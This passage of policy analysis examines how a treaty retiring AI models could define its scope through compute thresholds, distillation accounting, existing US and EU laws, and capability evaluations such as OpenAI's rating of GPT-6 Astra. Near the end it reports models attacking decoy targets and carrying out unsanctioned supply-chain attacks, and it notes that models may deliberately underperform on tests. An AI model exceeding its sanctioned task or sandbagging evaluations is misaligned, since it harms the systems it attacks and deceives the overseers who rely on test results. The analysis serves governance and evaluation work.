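Miotti also drew the upper line at 10^24 FLOP, but started regulation at 10^21, a tenth of MIRI's reporting limit. States would review the upper threshold at least once a year in Geneva. His treaty has far fewer provisions for checking compliance than MIRI's, and leaves most of that question to later negotiations about an international agency.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals of this kind and found thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25. The thresholds vary partly because crossing them leads to oversight in some proposals and a ban in others. Under the conditional treaty they recommend, a model above the threshold would be audited, along with its developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could halt development if the audits led it to find the risk unacceptable.

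Some of the proposals in their review would let an international institution build models that national developers may not. One would give a joint laboratory sole responsibility for models above 10^23 FLOP and ban everyone, including the laboratory, from going above 2.5 × 10^25. That arrangement would suit a dismantlement agreement that provides for a jointly designed successor, because a flat ban at 10^24 would probably prohibit the successor too. The MIRI draft could allow a successor only through its power to grant exceptions.

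### From halting to retiring

Parties to a dismantlement agreement would need most of the MIRI draft's provisions anyway, to stop a government from training replacements for the models it had given up. With 1,000 hidden H100s, a government could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about five weeks.

The draft deliberately leaves existing models in use. Scher and colleagues write that if a model that could cause catastrophic harm when run already exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures than those in the draft. A dismantlement agreement presupposes that such models, or at least models that a rival fears, already exist.

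The simplest change is to the list of prohibited acts. Miotti would have states prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the upper threshold. A ban on possession would cover a model trained years ago. However, his wording has a loophole because it sets the threshold by the compute "required" to develop a system. As methods improve, the owner of a model that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train could argue that developing it would now require only half as much. A dismantlement clause should refer to the compute actually used.

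#### Which models a 10^24 line would catch

Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and there must be more now. MIRI puts the number above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 as of 2025, the first of which was GPT-4. In the table, the figures for DeepSeek's models and for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, come from Scher and colleagues. The figures for GPT-3, Meta's Llama models and Microsoft's Phi-4 come from applying the 6-FLOP rule of thumb to the model sizes and token counts that the developers published.

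| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^24? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 × 10^23 | No |
| Phi-4 | 8 × 10^23 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| GPT-4 | Over 10^25 | Yes |

The line would cover the flagship models of both powers, along with many that are now far from the best. It would also cover some weaker models while exempting stronger ones. When Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, it reported that the model beat Llama 3.3 70B on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics, with roughly an eighth of the training compute. Microsoft had trained it partly on text written by larger models.

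#### Attaching a number to a model

The MIRI draft limits training runs, but a dismantlement clause has to define how much compute counts toward a model. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3, so counting only the last stage would wrongly leave out the compute used to train V3. A model's total should include the compute used to train every earlier model whose weights it started from.

It's harder to decide how much compute to count for a model that learned from another model's outputs. If it inherited none of the teacher's compute, developers could easily use distillation to stay under the line. The extra training of the 8-billion-parameter student described earlier comes to about a twentieth of MIRI's reporting limit and would take about eight hours on 16 H100s. But if every student inherited its teacher's full total, the clause would cover nearly all recent language models, because developers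 train them on web pages and the web contains a lot of text from large models. The parties would need a cut-off between deliberate distillation and accidental exposure, and would have to prove which side of it a model was on.

#### Measuring a run that is already over

Inspectors can measure the compute used in a training run only while it is running, because the finished weights show how many parameters the model has but not how many tokens it trained on. A model with 14 billion parameters, the size of Phi-4, crosses 10^24 FLOP at about 12 trillion tokens. Phi-4 used about 10 trillion, but an inspector could not tell from the weights whether it had trained on 10 trillion or 13 trillion.

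The owner's training logs would show how much compute was used to train a model, if they are complete and have not been falsified. A rival could compare them with records of chips and electricity, but no foreign inspector would have been watching when those records were made. Scher and colleagues note that public data allow confident estimates of training compute for only some of the models in their own chart.

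This takes away much of the reason for using compute, because once a model is finished, its compute becomes hard to measure and testing becomes possible. The uncertainty matters mainly for models close to the line, which are the ones a party would most want to argue about. Nobody could pass off a flagship model well above the line as a run of 10^24 FLOP.

#### Hardware limits for running a model

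The 16-chip limit would also need to change. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, a little over half the memory that the draft allows in an undeclared cluster. The model uses 37 billion of those parameters for each token, which takes about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP. Even at a tenth of their rated 16-bit speed, 16 H100s could generate around 20,000 tokens per second. A party could therefore keep a forbidden model and make serious use of it on hardware it never had to declare.

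Monitors would have a harder job at declared sites too. Scher and colleagues point out that training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables can prevent training while allowing inference. But slow cables would allow inference on forbidden models as well as permitted ones. A more promising method in their draft is for inspectors to rerun a sample of the declared work and check that the results match. If the agreement named the permitted models and inspectors held copies of them, they could check whether the outputs came from one of those models. They would still need a way to know that the operator had declared all the work on the chips.

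### Is compute a good enough proxy?

Defenders of compute thresholds usually propose a more modest use for them than a ban at 10^24 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, treats training compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the argument rests on scaling laws, the fairly regular relationships researchers have found between training compute and capability, and on the link between greater capability and greater risk.

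Heim and Koessler also considered other measures. Architecture and training methods are hard to express as a number, and there is no standard way to measure data quality. The number of parameters is a simple measure, but they consider training compute easier to monitor. A model with fewer parameters can also be more capable. Llama 3.1 8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but it took more than twice the compute to train and is a much better model.

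In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to support a fixed threshold. Scaling laws describe patterns in past models and may not hold for future ones. Scholefield and colleagues cite her among the researchers who would combine several measures instead. Phi-4 supports her argument, because its carefully chosen training data made up for a large difference in compute.

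Much of this disagreement is about what a threshold is for. A threshold can be a crude filter if a better test follows it, because the test can clear harmless models with only some loss of the regulator's time. But the test can't catch a dangerous model that the filter missed, because nobody examines that model. Domestic regulators may accept a few misses, especially if they expect the most dangerous models to be the largest, but a rival may build a model precisely because the filter misses it. Heim and Koessler's argument is therefore a good one for using compute to decide which models the parties must declare and test, but a much weaker one for allowing every model below the threshold to be kept.

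Proposals from 2025 mostly keep a compute threshold and try to stop it going out of date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests for dangerous capabilities miss dangers nobody has thought to test for, whereas a compute limit applies before any danger appears. It proposes running a broad set of capability tests on new models and lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. If developers could use 5 × 10^23 FLOP to match performance that took 10^24 FLOP a year earlier, the threshold would fall to 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The paper would add a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

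Lowering the threshold works for a halt, where it affects only future runs. In a dismantlement agreement, it would also ban existing models that were legal the day before. A model trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and the methods of 2024 doesn't become more dangerous when someone finds a better method in 2026, but its owner would have to delete it. The parties could avoid this by judging each model against the threshold for the year it was trained. They would then have to verify the date as well as the compute, and anyone cheating would have an incentive to claim that a new model was an old one.

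#### Inference scaling

Even a threshold that kept up with training methods would miss capability gained through inference scaling. This means having a model write out long chains of reasoning, or try a problem many times, before it answers. Since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, developers have used this approach to get better results without changing a model's weights or adding to its training compute.

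A simple calculation shows how much repeated attempts can add. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of finding a working attack on a computer system in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

The user needs some way to recognise success, which for a cyberattack often means just checking whether it worked. A model that fails once will often fail again for the same reason, so the gain is usually smaller in practice. But the attempts take very little computing. For an 8-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, all 100 attempts take about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, or ten seconds on 16 H100s running at a tenth of their rated 16-bit speed.

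The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that a rapid shift towards inference in deployment would undermine efforts to govern AI through training compute thresholds. He treats inference used during training separately and considers its effects less certain. A developer can have a model reason at length, keep its best answers, and train the next model to produce similar answers without the long reasoning. The MIRI draft covers reinforcement learning and self-play, so it presumably counts the compute a model uses for its attempts during such a run. It does not specify whether to count the compute a separate model used to write training text beforehand. In the earlier distillation example, writing the answers took about three times as much compute as training the student on them, and the total could exclude all the compute used to write them.

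Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They cite OpenAI's reasoning models as an early sign that AI progress may come to depend less on large training runs, and think their agreement would probably be sufficient if states adopted it soon. They also warn that a method that uses inference or fine-tuning much more effectively could emerge with little notice. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include post-training and inference. Including inference would be awkward because a model's total compute would grow with every use, so a harmless but popular chatbot would eventually exceed any threshold.

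A limit on hardware restricts inference better than a limit on training does. A government that used a hundred times more inference to make up for a small model's weakness would need a hundred times more chip time for every task. It could still do this for a few important targets on 16 hidden chips, but to do it across its armed forces or economy, it would need clusters large enough that a rival might find them.

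## How existing laws define a covered AI model

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute as the main measure of which AI models their laws cover. These laws require developers to document their models, assess the risks and report serious incidents. None of them bans a model just for being above the threshold, so a drafting mistake would have much smaller consequences than in a dismantlement agreement.

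### The EU's two tiers

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market have extra time to comply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to make it easier to implement and reduce overlap with other rules, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

The lower tier covers every general-purpose model, defined as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Companies could dispute whether a model fits that definition, so the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, added a threshold for training compute. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or images or video from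 a text prompt.

The Commission chose the threshold of 10^23 FLOP by looking at models with roughly one billion parameters, a size mentioned in the Act's preamble. Training its eight example models took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model that took the least compute has 3.8 billion parameters. Another has only 600 million but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text, so the threshold covers it but not the larger model.

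The Commission treats the 10^23 FLOP figure only as a guide. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it can handle a wide range of tasks.

The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Their developers must also test for dangers, reduce them, and protect the model against theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its cumulative training compute is above 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training begins. It can contest the presumption, but it has to supply the evidence and follow the rules in the meantime. It can't rely on its safeguards to do so, because the Commission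 looks at what the model can do without them.

The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this power is meant for models that may pose systemic risks despite being below the threshold. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

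The presumption and the power to designate help correct a scope that covers too many models or too few. Most companies can quickly tell from the numerical threshold whether their model is covered, and officials with technical advice handle the exceptions. Rival states could probably copy the presumption if a model's owner were willing to reveal enough about it to argue for an exemption. The power to designate would be much harder to copy, because the United States would hardly let a Chinese official add an American model to the list, and a council with vetoes like those in the MIRI draft would deadlock on the most important models.

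The Commission also treats "the most advanced models" as a moving standard, so a model can drop out of the upper tier because better ones appear. This would be a mistake in a dismantlement agreement, though it makes sense for a regulator concerned with the newest products. A model that can help attack a power grid doesn't lose that ability when a competitor releases a stronger one. The Commission can adjust the 10^25 compute threshold too. It made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

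#### When a modified model counts as new

Under the guidelines, a model remains the same model whatever its developer does to it after the first large training run. If another company modifies the model, that company takes on a developer's duties only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently this large.

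This would work quite well for models that the parties had agreed to retire. A fine-tuned copy would count as the old model and would also have to be retired. A copy changed enough to count as new would still be presumed to belong in the upper tier, because the original did.

The one-third threshold would work badly for models that the parties had agreed to keep. A government could post-train a permitted model with up to a third of the compute originally used to train it and claim that nothing had changed. For Phi-4, that would allow about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly three times the MIRI draft's ceiling for post-training. A list of permitted models' hashes, based on the Washington Naval Treaty's list of ships, would prevent this, because a changed model would no longer match its listed hash.

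### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold. American bills took the idea of a high compute threshold from a 2023 order by President Biden, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That order also set a much lower threshold for biological models.

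Under the California statute, as published by Counsel Stack, the original training run counts toward the threshold, and so do any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into successive runs, as it could under the MIRI draft.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now has the same definition as California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scopes as identical except for a few qualifiers in New York's, such as a requirement that a model have some connection to the state.

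The wording has a gap for companies that modify somebody else's model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it on a few servers. The result is a frontier model, but on a plain reading the start-up is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the law. Lawyers don't seem to regard the question as settled, since Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

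#### The distillation clause that New York dropped

The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered distilled models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as either one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" whose own compute cost "exceeds five million dollars". An earlier draft on the New York State Senate website had no minimum cost for distilled models.

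Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and objected in a memorandum that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the whole article, including this clause, and replaced it with one that does not mention distillation. In mid-November, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026) still listed the April 2026 revision as the latest.

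The amendments brought New York's law into line with California's, which has no distillation clause, and that may be the only reason New York dropped its own. Hochul's objection, as quoted, is not specifically about distillation.

Even if the clause had stayed, it would have missed most of the models that rival states would worry about. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent and runs at half its rated 16-bit speed, the clause's $5 million minimum pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the amount at which the MIRI draft bans a training run outright. The bill also counted only the compute cost of the final training run, not the cost of having the teacher write the training text.

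The definition of distillation had other loopholes. It applied to "supervised learning", where a student model learns to reproduce examples. A developer might have argued that it did not cover reinforcement learning in which the teacher model only grades the student's attempts. The student also had to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities". A small model that kept its teacher's skill at cyberattacks and little else might not have qualified.

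The teacher model in a distillation had to be a frontier model itself, trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could have distilled a large model into a medium one and then the medium one into a small one, and the small one would have been exempt regardless of its cost.

Finally, the bill put duties only on "large developers", defined as those that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A newcomer that spent $6 million distilling a flagship American model would have had no duties. In practice, the clause on distilled models would mostly have applied to large companies' smaller versions of their own models.

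### Three ways to count a distilled model

When a "student" model is trained on text written by a "teacher" model, a law or treaty based on compute can count only the compute used to train the student, that plus the compute the teacher used to write the text, or both of those plus the compute used to train the teacher. This choice can affect which models are covered more than the level of the threshold does.

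Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter student from random weights on 100 billion tokens written by a teacher. The teacher uses 100 billion parameters for each token and took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The rules of thumb for training and inference give:

student's training ≈ 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^11 = 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP

writing the text ≈ 2 × 10^11 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^22 FLOP

| What counts | Student's total (FLOP) | Position under the MIRI draft |
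|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 4.8 × 10^21 | Allowed without a report |
| The student's training and the writing of the text | 2.5 × 10^22 | Allowed only with advance approval and inspectors present |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 3 × 10^25 | Banned |

The weights and abilities of the student are the same in every row.

#### Counting the student's training alone

An inspector who counts only the compute used to train the student model needs its parameter count and the number of tokens it trained on. The inspector can get only the parameter count from the weights, but the developer should have records of both. This compute total leaves out nearly everything that made the student capable.

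A developer would probably start with an existing model's weights rather than random ones. If it started with Llama 3.1 8B and the rule included the compute used to train those weights, the total would be about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and the student would need approval even if the rule excluded the teacher's contribution.

The California and New York laws are closest to this approach. They refer to the original training run and later modifications but don't mention the computing used to write training text. Someone could argue that this computing counts anyway, because the list of what to include is not exhaustive.

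#### Adding the teacher's writing

To count the compute used to generate a student model's training text, an inspector must also find out which teacher model generated it, how many parameters that model uses per token, and how many tokens it generated. The student's developer may not know all of this. If it bought access to another company's model over the internet, it knows how many tokens it received but perhaps not the model's size.

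A teacher model may generate far more text than the student is trained on, because developers often keep only the best answers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on ten, the computing for all 100 counts. In the example, a developer that kept one token in fifty would have used 10^24 FLOP to generate the text, which would put the student in the banned band. An inspector who saw only the final training data could not tell how much text had been discarded. Records of the discarded text would be among the teacher's inference logs, where generating training data may look much like ordinary use.

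The European Commission adopts this approach for its upper tier but excludes publicly accessible synthetic text, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. This exemption is sensible for companies, but a government could exploit it by having a research institute publish the teacher's answers before anyone trained on them. The student's total would then fall back to 4.8 × 10^21. For the EU's lower threshold of 10^23, the guidelines count only computing that directly changes the model's parameters, so the computing used to generate the teacher's answers doesn't count.

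#### Adding the teacher's training

Including the teacher's training requires knowing the training history of another model, and possibly of several more if the teacher was itself a student. Some of those models may belong to other companies or countries. If the parties have already deleted the teacher, an inspector has only the records its owner chose to keep.

The European Commission's guidelines expressly exclude the computing used to train the teacher model in distillation. An earlier draft seems to have included it, since *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting teacher models and cites that draft in support.

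The exclusion is defensible for a domestic regulator because the teacher model is already subject to the law, and a company that releases a small student model usually has no reason to hide where it came from. It is harder to defend in an agreement between rivals, where the teacher may no longer exist and a government may be trying to keep the student.

A total that includes the teacher's training also no longer really measures computing. If a developer makes ten students from the teacher in the example, each gets a total of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, although the teacher was trained only once. The rule in effect bans descendants of large models. A scope clause could state such a ban directly, as New York's 2025 bill tried to. Inspectors would then not have to reconstruct the teacher's compute, but they would still have the harder task of establishing where a student came from.

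### What a law can rely on

The EU lets developers calculate their own totals, either from their chip use or from the model's size and number of training tokens. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used slightly more than 10^25. The guidelines also count all operations the same, whatever their precision. This is simpler than the MIRI draft's method, but it lets a developer lower its total by doing the same work in fewer, more precise operations.

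The Commission can tolerate this because it has other powers. It can demand documents, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and designate a model whose developer failed to report it. But so far the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

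New York's fines are much smaller, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and they apply to companies with revenue above $500 million. The law probably relies more on the ordinary consequences of being caught lying to a state attorney general. Employees may also expose a company that lies. California's law bars retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks, but New York removed a similar section from its act, according to Cooley.

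Legislators can also use vague words because courts will interpret them. The exact meaning of "material modification" is unclear, but a judge can decide it, and both the developer and the state have to accept the ruling. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they consent, and neither the United States nor China has given general consent in advance. Under a dismantlement agreement, each government could keep its own reading of a vague term. Negotiators would therefore need clearer definitions than legislators do, or a joint commission that both sides trusted to interpret them.

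Evidence of violations would also be weaker under an international agreement than under existing laws. A court can order a company to produce training logs it has withheld, but a government accused of cheating controls both the logs and the officials who would search for them. A rival government can threaten to withdraw, but withdrawing would end the agreement.

These laws also barely address models that governments own. Under New York's law, a developer must be a "person", which the law defines to include only nongovernmental organisations. Duties under the EU's AI Act begin when someone places a model on the market, and the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Existing law therefore offers the least guidance on the systems that rival states would most want to retire.

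### Covering developers instead of models

California and New York apply a second test, based on the developer's revenue. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, is above $500 million has to publish a detailed safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of its risk assessments. Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties, so the full requirements may not apply to a laboratory that has billions from investors but no product to sell.

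*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on federal proposals, makes this criticism of an earlier draft bill but finds the problem fixed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), whose basic duties apply regardless of revenue. The bill's heavier duties depend partly on how much a developer spends on AI, and the top tier would include roughly five companies. Spending is also a better test than revenue for a dismantlement agreement, since a military laboratory may have a huge budget and no revenue.

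A scope clause could go further and cover models of any size held by a listed organisation. If a listed laboratory distilled its flagship model into a smaller one, the smaller model would be covered because of who made it. Inspectors would not have to count FLOP or prove what text it was trained on. They would also have a known set of offices, storage systems and staff to examine, which is easier than searching a whole country for files.

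Covering every model held by a listed organisation would include the many harmless ones that large AI companies have, such as spam filters and translation tools. The parties could reduce the burden by requiring a listed organisation to declare all its models but retire only those that fail a further test.

Stopping models from leaving the listed organisations is harder. Under New York's 2025 bill, a buyer that acquired full rights to a frontier model also acquired the seller's duties. The bill's successor includes affiliates when measuring revenue. But a government can move a project without a sale or a subsidiary, by sending a few researchers and a portable drive to an army laboratory or a university. New York's final law exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, and a similar exemption in a treaty would make universities an attractive place to put a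 forbidden model. Outsiders can also distil a model if they can get enough of its outputs.

A model is harder to hide if more kinds of organisation have duties under the law. CSIS points out that California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered auditors and companies that supply computing power. If data centre operators had to declare their customers, inspectors could compare those declarations with the developers' own.

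Each government would still be responsible for every organisation on its territory, listed or not, because otherwise it could create a new, unlisted one. Inspectors would mainly use the list to decide where to inspect. Each government would have to declare every organisation that had ever trained, stored or run a covered model, and failing to declare one would be a violation in itself, even if the model was gone by the time inspectors arrived.

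## Drawing the line by what a model can do

The parties to a dismantlement agreement worry about what a system can do, and compute and ownership are proxies for that. The largest American developers already sort their models by capability. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a written policy that names dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for them, and requires stronger safeguards once a model crosses one. In September 2026 each company made a decision under its policy that shows how much judgement it takes to apply these thresholds.

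### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical level for each. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, meaning one that its owner has set up to resist attack. It also reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".

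On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI first said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then unreleased. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its new security rules. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level.

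Some of the tests behind this decision were automated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one that uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra got a perfect score, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but exploited a different published one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and it found and used two zero-days.

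Longer trials against real software gave stronger evidence. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. They could step in for safety and check the results, but they could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the released version's defences and asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

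These trials are good evidence that Astra can defeat hardened software without expert guidance. But the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes two successes, one against a browser and the other against an operating system. A person also had to notice that the first browser build was too easy. OpenAI had to decide whether this evidence was enough to meet the threshold.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, ran its own trials of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cooperation. According to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra did break into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but with the sandbox turned off, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

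OpenAI and Irregular reached different results on the point the threshold depends on. Irregular tested without internet access, while OpenAI's experts allowed web access and long runs, which may partly explain the difference. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI is withholding the product names and attack details while some systems may still be unpatched.

Irregular's difficulty ratings also look rough. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the challenges Irregular rated hard and only 14% of those it rated easy. If a treaty retired any model able to solve "hard" challenges, which models it covered would depend heavily on who rated the challenges.

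### Anthropic's rating of Claude Opus 5.5

In September, Anthropic (2026) placed Claude Opus 5.5 between its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, above CB-1 and below CB-2. CB-1 concerns known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, a model crosses it by significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. A model crosses it if it can functionally replace that expertise, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

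CB-2 is harder to test than CB-1 because no short quiz can show whether a model could replace a leading specialist over a long project. For its most advanced models, Anthropic combines automated tests with trials involving experts and other participants, then makes a judgement. It held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

A group called MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that decision and pointed out that it depended on labour-intensive human trials. The review was not about Opus 5.5. It was also a weaker kind of outside check than Irregular's, because reviewers who work from published documents can question a developer's reasoning but can't run the model again with better tools.

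Anthropic rated two cheaper models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, largely by comparing them with Opus 5.5. They did less well on most tests, so it concluded that they were also below CB-2. Inspectors with hundreds of models to sort would probably have to do the same. This carries some risk, because a model that is weaker overall can be stronger at one task. Haiku 5.5, for example, beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

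The wording of CB-2 has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old text concerned helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new text requires a model that can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may well be one, but the new wording looks harder to meet. If a state could clarify a treaty threshold in this way, it could take a system out of scope without changing the system.

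### How the set-up changes the result

A model's test score depends on its set-up, including the harness, which is the software that feeds the model information, manages its working memory and carries out its actions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

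METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the assumptions used, and did not consider these figures robust. If an agreement retired every model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a normal working week, it would cover GPT-5.6 Sol under the two higher estimates but not the lowest.

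Safeguards can change a score even more than a harness does. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit under its normal restrictions and 92% with the access OpenAI gives approved defenders. A scope clause would have to use the higher figure, because a state that owns a model can remove its restrictions.

Refusals also complicate scoring. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, and Astra refused so many that it scored 63%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer to get an upper bound, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI treats 80% as a warning sign on this test, so Astra was below that level under the first scoring rule and above it under the second.

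The better solution is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse requests. OpenAI does this in its tests for the Critical level in biology. Under a dismantlement agreement, this would require a government to let its rival use the least restricted version of its most powerful system.

Tests of how a model tends to behave also give inconsistent results. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking tasks and placed decoy targets in the surrounding systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software it depends on. A state could also retrain a well-behaved model to behave differently.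 Good behaviour is therefore a poor reason to exempt a system that has the dangerous skill.

### Testing models that already exist

Scher and colleagues based their proposed halt on compute because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. That objection to capability thresholds doesn't apply to models that already exist, but two other problems do.

#### Proving that a model lacks an ability

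A single working attack proves that a model can break into a browser, but a failed attempt proves very little. Suppose a model makes n independent attempts and all of them fail. With 95% confidence, testers can conclude only that its chance of success on each attempt is below about

3 ÷ n

After 100 failed attempts, the chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, someone making 100 more attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

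To be fairly sure that an attacker with 1,000 attempts had no more than a 1% chance of success, testers would need to see about 300,000 failures in a row. Astra took 41 hours to break the released version of the browser. If each attempt ran that long, 300,000 attempts would take about 12 million hours of running time.

Real tests are usually far smaller. Irregular's hardest category has seven challenges, and Astra solved none. If those seven are a fair sample of similar targets, Astra might still solve up to about 35% of those targets, because a model with that success rate would fail all seven challenges about one time in twenty.

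These calculations also apply only to the set-up the testers used. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound, since fine-tuning, longer runs or a different harness could bring out more capability. Models can also deliberately underperform on tests, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges.

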